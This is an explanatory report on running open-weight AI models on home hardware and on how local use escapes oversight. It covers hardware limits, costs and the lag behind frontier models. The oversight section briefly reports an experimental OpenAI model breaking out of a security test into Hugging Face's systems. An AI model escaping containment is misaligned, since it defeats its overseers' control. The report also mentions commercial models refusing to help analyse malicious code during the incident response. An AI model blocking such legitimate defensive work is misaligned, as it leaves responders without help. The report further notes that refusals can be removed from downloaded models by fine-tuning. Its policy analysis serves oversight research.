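# Capable AI on consumer hardware: what can run beyond regulators' reach, and what that does to oversight

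## What counts as running AI at home, and what do regulators watch now?

A local AI model runs on hardware its user owns and controls. Most people instead use AI through a website or an app such as ChatGPT, which sends their text to a data centre where a company's machines work out the reply. Running a model locally takes a computer with enough memory and a copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Many developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with such a computer can download and run them. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, traces the practice to Meta's Llama, the first prominent downloadable model to come near ChatGPT's abilities. It reached a wide public in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched large closed models of the time.

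AI oversight developed around data centres. Sokhansanj, an engineer and lawyer who reviewed the literature on AI policy, found that its writers mostly assume, often without saying so, that AI will run on computers that regulators can find. A laptop at home does not fit that assumption. How much this matters depends on what the laptop can run and what the regulator wants to know.

### One offline session, step by step

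On November 20, 2026, the American company Thinking Machines Lab released the model Inkling 2 Mini and published its weights. The company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes how its researchers used the model during a flight, on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory. With the laptop in airplane mode, the model built a playable flight simulator in a few minutes. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) reports a second demonstration, in which one offline MacBook ran all 20 villagers of a small pixel town.

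Suppose a private person does the same. The shop that sells the laptop records an ordinary sale. The buyer then installs a program that runs models, such as the desktop app LM Studio. According to LM Studio's *Offline Operation*, the app needs the internet to find and download models and to fetch updates, but its core functions then work offline. Under the app's privacy policy (LM Studio, 2026), its maker, Element Labs, receives search queries without a name attached and, at each check for updates, the app version, operating system and internet (IP) address. Element Labs may give information to authorities when the law requires it, but it says it cannot link what it holds to any one person, so a court order would produce very little.

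The download itself leaves the best trace. Hugging Face, the main public host for such files, counts downloads on its own servers, and according to its *Models Download Stats* the user's computer sends no extra information for the count. Organisations that publish models there can pay for logs, which Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes as having one line per request, with the time, the model, the country, the region or city, and a code that stands for the user's account or IP address. Nobody can turn the code back into the account or address, but Hugging Face's servers must receive the real address to send the file. The user's internet provider sees a transfer of about 20 GB, smaller than many video games. The public sees only a download count, such as the 7,281 that Ollama's *inkling-2-mini*, the model's page on another download site, has shown. These counts are a poor measure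 of how many people have a model, because one person may download it several times and pass copies to any number of others.

Once the user switches off the network connection, nobody outside the room sees anything. The prompts, replies and any documents stay on the disk, so an investigator who already has a reason to seize the laptop may find the chat history. Recipients can also see whatever the user later sends them, such as an email or a piece of software.

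The model also works less well offline, because a model of this size cannot hold many facts in its weights. Thinking Machines Lab writes that Inkling 2 Mini makes up for this by searching the web and using other tools. A user who wants the best results will often reconnect it, and then search engines and websites can log its requests, though they may not be able to tell that a local model sent them.

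### The vocabulary

Weights are also called parameters, especially when people count them. Inkling 2 Mini has 26.4 billion parameters. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Inkling 2 Mini is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only a small part of its weights for each token, in this case 3.4 billion. It also runs its middle layers three times, which brings the total to 5.4 billion weight uses per token.

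Training produces the weights. The developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at each step. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions, as the laptop did on the plane. Fine-tuning is a short further training that changes how a finished model behaves. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who has the weights can use it to undo that training.

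Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private. Open-weight models are often called "open source", but Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, considers the term imprecise because developers seldom publish their training data or code. Open-weight models can also run on machines the user doesn't own. Hall cites a Mozilla count in which seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, an online marketplace whose customers use AI services over the internet, were Chinese and open-weight.

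Computation is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. By a common rule of thumb, inference takes two FLOP per weight used per token, so Inkling 2 Mini needs about 11 billion FLOP to write one token. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, enough for Inkling 2 Mini to write some 46 quadrillion tokens. Grok 4 was a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time, so comparing its training with small-scale use is deliberately lopsided. The comparison matters here because oversight based on computing power can only find things that need a lot of it.

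Researchers measure amounts of hardware in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the future of AI, calculates this figure by dividing a chip's Total Processing Performance by the H100's, which is about 15,800. This rating combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on. A chip rated at 4,000 counts as about a quarter of an H100. One H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training, so it would have to run continuously for about 16,000 years to complete Grok 4's training run.

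### Six sizes of machine

"At home" covers very different machines. It helps to sort them into tiers:

- Laptop: a portable computer with plenty of memory. For Inkling 2 Mini, Ollama asks for a Mac with at least 32 GB.
- Single gaming card: a desktop computer with one graphics card of the kind sold for video games. Meta built its 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer for this tier, and Verdict reported at its release in August 2026 that it runs on a Mac or PC with one consumer card. The model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026), adds that it needs neither cloud infrastructure nor network access.
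- Large-memory desktop: a small machine for AI work whose graphics processor can draw on a large pool of memory. Dell's *LM Studio’s LM Link* gives the example of a desktop with Nvidia's GB10 chip, which runs models of 120 billion parameters where a thin laptop cannot. (Dell sells the machine.)
- A few linked desktops: two to four machines joined by fast cables, so that each holds part of a model too big for any one of them.
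- Small server: a single machine with several data-centre chips, typically eight, of the sort a company or a university laboratory owns.
- Data centre: anything from thousands of chips upwards. Epoch AI estimates that the site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic has the power of roughly 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion.

Consumer hardware is anything shops sell to the public without checks on the buyer. That includes everything on the list up to and including the linked desktops. The small server falls just outside the definition, although a wealthy hobbyist could physically keep one in a garage.

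The tiers are based on machines and sort models only loosely. *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026), an article on the Japanese local-model site Local Model Watch, describes how a group called Axel Labs ran a model of 748 billion parameters on one gaming card by pairing the card with a very large amount of ordinary computer memory. By parameter count alone, the model belongs several tiers higher. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, similarly lets a machine run larger models than it otherwise could.

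### Where oversight acts now

When someone uses a closed model through an app, up to four kinds of organisation stand between that person and an unwatched computation.

The developer decides what to train, which tests to run before release and whether to publish the weights. Laws that apply above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation, impose their duties on the developer.

The provider, often the same company, runs the model and sees every request. MIT Technology Review reported in October 2026, in an article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), that Anthropic screens the questions people put to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and can shut down accounts. Hall adds that companies in this position can change their safeguards as new risks emerge. Their control is far from complete, however. The second update to the *International AI Safety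 Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that sophisticated attackers get past a model's safeguards about half the time when given ten tries. But the provider sees each attempt and can act on the account before the attacker has used all ten.

Cloud companies rent out the machines. They know who pays the bill and how many chips each customer uses, and they can cut a customer off, but they do not necessarily look at what the customer computes.

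The chip supply chain underlies all of these, and a handful of companies make nearly all the chips that matter for large-scale AI. Outsiders can count much of the output. Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. It also uses customs records to estimate how much computing power each country imports.

Thinking Machines Lab offers Inkling 2 Mini in two ways, which differ in what regulators can watch. Customers can use it on Tinker, the company's own platform, where the company is the provider and receives their requests. They can also download it and run it at home, with no cloud company involved. The user is then the provider, and decides what the model may do and whether to keep any log. Chip counts don't help either. The AI 2027 forecast, for example, leaves out every chip with less than about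 a quarter of an H100's performance, and ordinary laptop chips fall below that threshold. The developer can shape the downloaded model only until its release. It can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to install it.

Running a downloaded open-weight model on rented machines is a middle case. No provider watches the requests, but the cloud company has the customer's name and payment record. Sokhansanj argues more broadly that open models in data centres generally need significant investment and a physical presence, both of which make oversight easier.

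The user also takes over the job of securing the system around the model. The harm an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer instead of only answering) can do depends on its surroundings. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model", including the permissions an agent gets and whether it works in an isolated environment. On a private machine, the owner chooses all of that. Proposals for governing open weights tend not to address these owners. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) assigns tasks to developers and their funders, to evaluators and standard-setters, and to governments, groups that don't include someone who merely downloads a model.

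### Four ways to lose oversight

The complaint that local models "undermine oversight" runs together several losses, and private hardware does not cause them all to the same degree.

A government may want to know who is training the most powerful models, and where. Running Inkling 2 Mini on a laptop doesn't make that harder to find out, because frontier training happens at large sites like New Carlisle. Outsiders have only patchy information about those sites because companies do not publish enough about them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled public reports on large AI clusters, covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's total performance in March 2025. For five leading developers, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes estimates pieced together from power disclosures, financial filings and studies of individual data centres. Private machines would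 widen these gaps only if people could do frontier training on many small computers at once.

Running a model at home removes almost all outside control over how it is used. There is no screening, the owner can remove any refusals, and there is no account to close. Some users have legitimate reasons for wanting this. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall recounts that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because the commercial American models it tried first had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

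A company can take a closed model offline the day it discovers a serious flaw, but nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have copied its weights, even if most of the copies run on closely monitored servers. Sokhansanj describes a model fine-tuned on a notoriously hateful section of the message board 4chan. Hugging Face quickly removed it, but it remained available for download elsewhere. *Public Safety*, part of a report on open weights by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, also notes that both the original model and modified versions are easy to distribute.

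The last loss concerns the ability to verify agreements between states. Hall wrote in September 2026, as Donald Trump and Xi Jinping prepared to discuss AI safety, that capable open models were spreading around the world while American companies called for stronger safeguards. If two governments agreed to limit AI, each would want evidence that the other was complying, and how home computers affect that evidence depends on what the agreement limits. A cap on the size of training runs or chip clusters would apply to installations that draw as much power as a city, and a few million gaming cards in separate homes would hardly affect it unless someone could make them work together. But to check a ban on using or possessing a certain model, inspectors would have to examine private computers, which Sokhansanj considers impractical and a violation of individual rights.

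## How does a large model fit on a machine bought in a shop?

The size of a computer's memory and the speed at which its processor can read that memory mostly determine which models it can run and how fast. Computing power, the quantity regulators count, matters little when a model is writing for one person. It matters much more when the model is reading long documents or serving many people, and those are the tasks where home machines fall furthest behind data centres.

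### Memory

The weights have to sit in fast memory while a model runs, because the processor needs them again for every token. The space required is roughly:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, which is two bytes. Qwen 3.8, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters, so its weights take up 54 GB.

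The working memory mainly holds numbers that the model computes for each token of text and needs again for every later token. The software keeps them in what engineers call the KV cache so that it doesn't have to repeat the work, and the cache grows with the length of the text. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) reports tests from October 15 in which Qwen 3.8 used up to 68 GB with 65,536 tokens of text, or about 50,000 words. Subtracting the weights leaves 14 GB, about 0.2 MB per token. Mistral Medium 3.5 needed 158 GB. Its weights take up 128 GB (128 billion parameters at one byte each), so its working memory came to about 30 GB.

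A buyer therefore needs a graphics card with enough memory for both the model and the text it is processing. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* puts a compressed, 4-bit version of Qwen 3.8 at around 17 GB. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB. At the rate in Apple's tests, the remaining 15 GB holds about 70,000 tokens of text, while an older card with 24 GB has room for about 33,000. Either is plenty for a chat, but an agent reading a software project can fill it quickly.

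### Speed

A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. To produce the next one, the processor has to fetch every weight in use from memory. It does very little arithmetic with each weight, so when only one person is using the model it spends most of its time waiting for data. This gives a simple ceiling:

top speed = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory per second. Apple's Mac Studio desktop with the M5 Ultra chip reads 1.2 TB per second. To run Qwen 3.8 at 16 bits, the processor must read 54 GB for each token, so this machine can write at most about 22 tokens, or roughly 16 words, per second. With 65,536 tokens of text already loaded, the processor must also read the working memory, which lowers the maximum to about 18 tokens per second.

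The older M3 Ultra reads 819 GB per second, which allows at most 15 tokens per second. Bandwidth alone would make the new machine 1.47 times as fast. In Apple's tests it was 1.6 times as fast, so it must also run somewhat closer to the limit set by its bandwidth.

Real machines vary a lot in how close they come to the formula's limit. RigBase, a website that collects speed measurements from owners of home computers, lists 105.8 tokens per second for the M4 Max chip running Qwen4-35B-A3B, a smaller Alibaba model, at 6 bits. This is the M4 Max's best result in RigBase's *Mac and MacBook local AI* (2026) without any technique for guessing tokens ahead. The chip reads 546 GB per second and must read about 2.9 GB for each token, so the measured speed is a little over half of the roughly 190 tokens per second that the formula allows.

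Some models can exceed the speed the formula gives. They come with a small extra part that drafts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks all of them in a single pass over its weights. When the drafts are right, one pass yields more than one token. On M5 Max machines with 64 GB, RigBase lists a best speed of 123.9 tokens per second for Qwen4-35B-A3B without drafting and 166.8 with it.

The machines people buy for this purpose make different trade-offs between memory and bandwidth. The table applies the formula to the 4-bit version of Qwen 3.8, without drafting and with little text loaded. The bandwidth figures for the M4 Max and Nvidia's GB10 come from Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon’s local AI performance with the Mac Studio* and *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio*, respectively.

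| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card, RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,800 GB/s | 106 tokens/s |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | up to 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 71 tokens/s |
| Mac Studio, M4 Max | 128 GB | 546 GB/s | 32 tokens/s |
| Small desktop, GB10 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 16 tokens/s |

The gaming card is the fastest of the four for any model that fits in its memory, but most large models don't fit. The other three have more memory and can hold much bigger models, but they run them more slowly.

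### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, so the model takes up less memory and less time to read. At 16 bits a weight can have 65,536 different values, and at 4 bits only 16. The software divides the weights into small blocks, stores a scale for each block, and rounds every weight to the nearest step on its block's scale.

A "4-bit" model takes more than 4 bits per weight because the scales also need space and the software usually keeps the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. Meta released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model, on October 15, 2026. Its weights alone would need more than 1.6 TB at 16 bits. Apple gives the size of the 4-bit version as about 493 GB, which works out to 4.8 bits per weight.

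The further the rounding goes, the more it damages the model. Rounding to 8 bits generally does very little damage, and Mistral publishes Medium 3.5 at 8 bits, so home users lose nothing by running that model at 8 bits. Four bits is the usual compromise, and below about three the errors tend to grow quickly. Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of open models, lists versions of Qwen4-35B-A3B in its guide *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, from about 10 GB at 1 bit to 40.5 GB at 8 bits. It suggests that owners of a 24 GB device start with a 4-bit version.

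Figures for the quality lost to compression are hard to interpret. *Qwen 4 (Qwen4-35B-A3B)* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives a figure of 95.2% for Unsloth's 4-bit version. Such a percentage may describe how often a compressed model picks the same next token as the original, or how much of the original's test score it keeps, and one is a poor guide to the other. If a compressed model chose a different token one time in twenty, most of the differences would be harmless changes of wording. But an agent may write tens of thousands of tokens during a task, and a single bad choice can lead it to take the wrong approach. Developers usually test their models at full precision, so the compressed copy on a home computer is probably a little worse than the published scores suggest, especially on long tasks.

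### Using only part of the model

A mixture-of-experts model can be made larger without becoming proportionally slower, because it uses only some of its weights for each token. It divides much of each layer into many blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. An ordinary "dense" model, such as Qwen 3.8, uses all its weights for every token.

Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on December 4, 2026, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. The model has 35 billion main parameters but uses only about 3.8 billion for each token, because a router sends the token through 8 of 256 experts, plus one that every token shares (Faisal, 2026, *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*). The computer still needs room for all 256 experts, because the next token may go to different ones.

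A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token can run much faster than a dense model, which uses all of them. Mistral Medium 3.5 is dense, so at 8 bits the processor must read 128 GB for every token, which limits an M5 Ultra to about 9 tokens per second. Muse Spark Open has more than six times as many parameters but uses only 42 billion of them per token. At 4 bits that is about 25 GB, so the same bandwidth would allow 47 tokens per second if one machine could hold the model.

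Qwen4-35B-A3B can also save memory by keeping some of its parameters on the computer's solid-state drive. Besides its main weights, it has about 20.5 billion parameters in a lookup table, called Engram by Alibaba, that stores patterns for short sequences of text. The model needs only a few rows at a time, so the whole table doesn't have to be in memory. With the table on the drive, the 3-bit versions need 17.2 to 19.4 GB of memory, according to Unsloth. A computer with 18 GB can run the smallest of these on short texts, with almost no memory to spare.

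Running out of memory slows a model down sharply. RigBase lists 44.4 tokens per second for a 3-bit version of the model on a basic M4 chip with 32 GB, but only 4.4 on an M3 with 24 GB. The two chips have similar bandwidth, so the second machine was probably ten times slower because it ran short of memory and kept fetching data from its drive. Older hardware with enough memory is much faster. A 64 GB machine with an M1 Max, a laptop chip from 2021, reached 78.3 tokens per second.

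### Several machines as one

Even at 4 bits per weight, Muse Spark Open is too big for any single Mac. The largest has 512 GB of memory, and the model's 493 GB of weights leave too little for everything else. Owners have to divide the model between machines, and there are two ways to do that.

In pipeline parallelism, the first computer holds the first half of the model's layers and the second computer holds the rest. The first computer processes each token and sends the result to the second. Apple describes this method as extremely simple to set up, and it needs little traffic between the machines. But it doesn't make a single conversation faster, because each computer sits idle while the other works.

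Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the machines, so they all work on the same token at once. Each machine has fewer weights to read, but the machines have to exchange results many times per token, and even short delays add up. Geerling's *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, which covers a cluster of four Macs from 2025, reports that a more direct way of moving data over the cable cut the delay from 300 microseconds to under 50. If a model has 60 layers and the machines exchange results twice in each, the 120 exchanges per token take 36 milliseconds at a delay of 300 microseconds, which alone would hold the model below 28 tokens per second. At 50 microseconds, they take 6 milliseconds.

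With four Mac Studios linked in this way, Apple got over 36 tokens per second from Muse Spark Open, faster than most people read. Together the machines read 4.8 TB per second from memory, which would allow almost 190 tokens per second if each only had to read its quarter of the active weights. Communication between the machines presumably accounts for much of the difference. When Apple (2026) announced the machines in August, it said four could be up to three times as fast as one. Adding more desktops mainly lets people run bigger models, with a much smaller gain in speed.

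Electricity is not an obstacle. One M5 Ultra machine drew a peak of about 300 watts in Apple's tests, so four would draw about as much at peak as a hair dryer.

### What the hardware costs

Two years of rising memory prices have made all of this much more expensive. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* gives a median price of $4,299 for June 2026, and by mid-September only third-party sellers had any, at $6,500 or more. Supply has since recovered, but prices haven't. On November 15 the cheapest card at the retailer Newegg cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears from Lenovo and HP* found complete computers with the card from about $9,000. Nvidia denies that it has discontinued the card. Lilly (2026), in *Is The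 GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?*, attributes the tight supply to high demand and to the share that goes to AI data centres, so home users now compete with those data centres for supply.

In October 2026, a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory cost $22,299, or $29,799 with the largest drive (Miller, 2026, *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*). The equivalent model cost $9,499 in March 2025. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* calculates that Apple now charges $37.26 per gigabyte for the upgrade to 512 GB, almost four times as much as in March 2025. The increase is roughly in line with the market, since the research firm IDC puts the rise in memory costs at about 350% in a year.

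Muse Spark Open runs on either two machines with 512 GB of memory or four with 256 GB. Two 512 GB machines cost $44,598, and four 256 GB machines with the same chip and the smallest drive cost about $43,200. In March 2025, two 512 GB Macs cost $19,000, so running the largest open models at home now costs more than twice as much as it did a year and a half ago. Buyers also have to wait for delivery, which Tom's Hardware reported in November was taking 13 to 15 weeks for the Mac Studio.

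Memory prices are currently reducing access, most of all at the top end, but designers are finding ways to use less memory. Qwen4's lookup table, for example, uses storage instead, which is much cheaper. Going from 1 TB to 16 TB of storage on the same Mac costs $7,500, or about 50 cents per gigabyte, around a seventy-fifth of the price of memory. Higher prices also affect only new purchases, so the owner of a five-year-old laptop with an M1 Max chip can replace last year's model with Qwen4-35B-A3B for free.

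Saving money is rarely a good reason to buy a big machine. In *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, Viticci (2026) describes running several personal assistants every day on a Mac with 256 GB. The review is enthusiastic, but Viticci concedes that the same money would buy several years of Anthropic's most expensive subscription, which would perform better. Viticci's reasons for running models locally anyway are privacy, control over costs and curiosity.

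### Why it is still not a data centre

The speed formula covers writing, but a model must first read the user's input. All the input tokens are available from the start, so the processor can work on many of them each time it fetches a weight. Willison, a software developer, explains that computing power therefore limits the reading stage, while memory bandwidth limits the writing stage. Home machines are weaker in computing power, so the company EXO paired two computers in an experiment that Willison describes. A GB10 machine with nearly four times the computing power of an M3 Ultra Mac read the input and sent the KV cache over a network cable to the Mac, which had three times the GB10's memory bandwidth and wrote the answer.

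Newer chips have narrowed the gap. In Apple's tests, the M5 Ultra started answering up to 4.6 times sooner than the M3 Ultra. Short inputs are hardly a problem now. In RigBase's data, one M5 Max processes input for Qwen4-35B-A3B at 3,136 tokens per second, so an 8,000-token text takes less than three seconds. But the model accepts up to about a million tokens, which would take more than five and a half minutes at that speed. The actual wait would be longer because the computation per token increases with the length of the text. Muse Spark Open uses 11 times as many parameters per token, so it needs correspondingly more computation to process the same text.

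This affects agents more than chats. An agent reads files, web pages and program output, and may write only a few lines in response. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has a benchmark that replays recorded agent sessions on local machines. Most of the work in it is reading, according to Tom's Hardware.

Home machines also serve few users at once. A data centre processes requests from many people together, so each time a chip reads a weight, it can use it for hundreds of tokens. A home machine running a single conversation has to read all the active weights to produce each token. It can process requests from several agents together in the same way, but it soon reaches its limits.

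Suppose 32 agents share a 512 GB Mac Studio that runs Qwen 3.8 at 16 bits, each with 65,536 tokens of text. They share one 54 GB copy of the weights, but each needs 14 GB of its own working memory. The total is 502 GB, which nearly fills the machine. The processor has to read almost all of this data for every round of new tokens, which takes 0.42 seconds, so each agent gets at most 2.4 tokens per second, compared with about 18 for an agent running alone. Together, the 32 agents still produce about four times as much text as one would.

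Mixture-of-experts models don't avoid this problem, because different agents' tokens go to different experts. If the choices were random, 32 tokens with 8 experts each would use nearly two thirds of Qwen4's 256 experts. The processor would then read most of the model in every round, and much of the saving would disappear. A data centre has enough requests to keep every expert in use.

Running nonstop at its best measured speed, an M5 Max would generate about 14 million tokens a day with Qwen4-35B-A3B, while four Mac Studios would generate about 3 million with Muse Spark Open.

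A rough calculation shows how much more a company could produce by serving Muse Spark Open from a large data centre. Each token takes 84 billion FLOP, using the rule of two FLOP per active parameter. At just a tenth of its peak speed, each H100 would account for about 1,200 tokens per second, or 100 million per day, some 33 times the output of the four Macs. A site with the computing power of 700,000 H100s, like the one in New Carlisle, would generate about 72 trillion tokens per day. That is enough to run 23 million agents, each as fast as the one conversation on the four Macs. The real figure could easily be several times higher or lower, but any plausible figure would still be far above the output of the four Macs.

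A private owner therefore can't run anything like the large teams of agents that AI companies can, but three million tokens is enough for a single task. It amounts to more than two million words, which is more than anyone could read in a day.

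## How far behind the best models are the ones people can run at home?

Home users trail the frontier because the most capable models are closed and the most capable open-weight models are too big for nearly every machine that people own. Researchers measure the gap as a lag, the time an open-weight or local model takes to match a level of ability that a frontier model has reached. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models of any size trail by between four and ten months, depending mostly on whose tests one trusts. A model that fits on one consumer machine probably trails by ten months to a little over a year.

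### From the frontier to the best open weights

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model so far and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

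The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as "not clearly better". Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the resamples, which is a generous threshold. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The comparisons can be very close. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The margin of uncertainty around each score spans more than ten points.

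The average gap was 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a gain that took OpenAI eight and a half months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months and a gap of 7 points, so if anything, open-weight models have fallen slightly further behind since then.

The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyber abilities in October 2026, based on a cyber-specific index. The top open-weight model on that index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Open-weight models* also puts the lag at about 7 months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

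A few months before, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had concluded in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models lagged by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. In the second, a model had to carry out a long attack on a simulated company network by itself. One of these attacks takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. On that attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

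The timing of this comparison makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen, so GLM-5.2 could match a model from February and still be far behind those from April. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. According to Epoch's October figure, GLM-5.3 is roughly where the frontier stood in March or April, so open models may only now be reaching the point at which the jump began.

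### Why private tests show a longer lag

Anyone can read a public benchmark's questions. Some get into training data by accident, and a developer can also keep adjusting a model to raise its score, which tends to improve the score more than the underlying ability. Only the testers have a private benchmark's questions.

A 2026 analysis measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It set a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones on January 20, 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. From about 110 such crossings, the analysis estimated the current lag at 4 to 6 months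 on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

Tuning to the test probably explains much of the difference, but other factors contribute. People who run private benchmarks don't want to send their questions to a Chinese developer's servers, so they often test the model on another company's machines, and small faults in that company's setup can lower the score. The private tests also cover different subjects from the public ones. All three benchmarks that the analysts classed as reasoning were private, and reasoning showed the longest lag. Leaked questions may also make closed models look better than they are on two benchmarks. OpenAI has had access to part of the private mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and the makers of the ARC puzzles have to send their questions to closed companies'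 servers to test the models there.

Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index is one of the most quoted rankings, has moved towards private tests too. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) gave them more weight in the index "to prevent gaming". In version 5, launched on October 27, 60% of the index rests on questions or answers that outsiders can't see. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points in the previous version and by 12 in version 5. Version 5 also has harder tasks, including scientific research done by an agent, so tuning doesn't account for the whole change. The model 12 points behind was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. The best models that people could download were 26 points behind.

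The private lag is the better guide to what a downloaded model can do on a person's real task, because nobody has tuned the model to that task. Epoch thinks its own four-month estimate is too short for the same reason, and adds that closed companies sometimes don't release their best models, so benchmarks don't cover them.

### From the best open weights to one machine

In August 2025 Epoch AI measured the whole distance from the frontier to a single gaming card. It assumed 4-bit weights and about 8,000 tokens of text, which allowed models of up to 28 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 and 40 billion on an RTX 5090. It then drew one trend line through the best models of that size and another through the frontier, and calculated how far apart they ran. The lag came to between 6 and 12 months:

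- 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index of the time
- 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro and 7.4 on GPQA-Diamond, two tests of knowledge and reasoning
- 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one

For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, which has 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier, when it was the best model in the world.

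On Epoch's general index, the best open-weight models of any size were about three months behind the best models at the time. Having to fit on a gaming card therefore added roughly three to nine months, though this estimate compares lags measured on different tests.

These results are over a year old, which in AI is long enough for both the best models and the ones people can run at home to change completely. Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index has more recent scores. According to *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 25, the highest of any model below 150 billion parameters. The frontier score is 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The table lists both scores alongside some others. They come from slightly different releases of version 5, so a difference of a point or two means little.

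| Model | Access | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | 65 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | weights not yet released in October | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | open weights, large | 32 |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed | 28 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | open weights, fits on a gaming card | 25 |
| Qwen 3.8 and Inkling 2 Mini | open weights, fit on a gaming card | 20 |

The new model comes close to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, as the news agency Europa Press (2026) stresses in its headline. But Luna scores less than half as much as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57 in October.

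Qwen4-35B-A3B is 40 points behind the frontier model, Claude Fable 5.2. It is only 7 points behind the best downloadable models, which are themselves 33 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In late 2026, then, a home user loses much more from not having the closed models' weights than from not owning a data centre.

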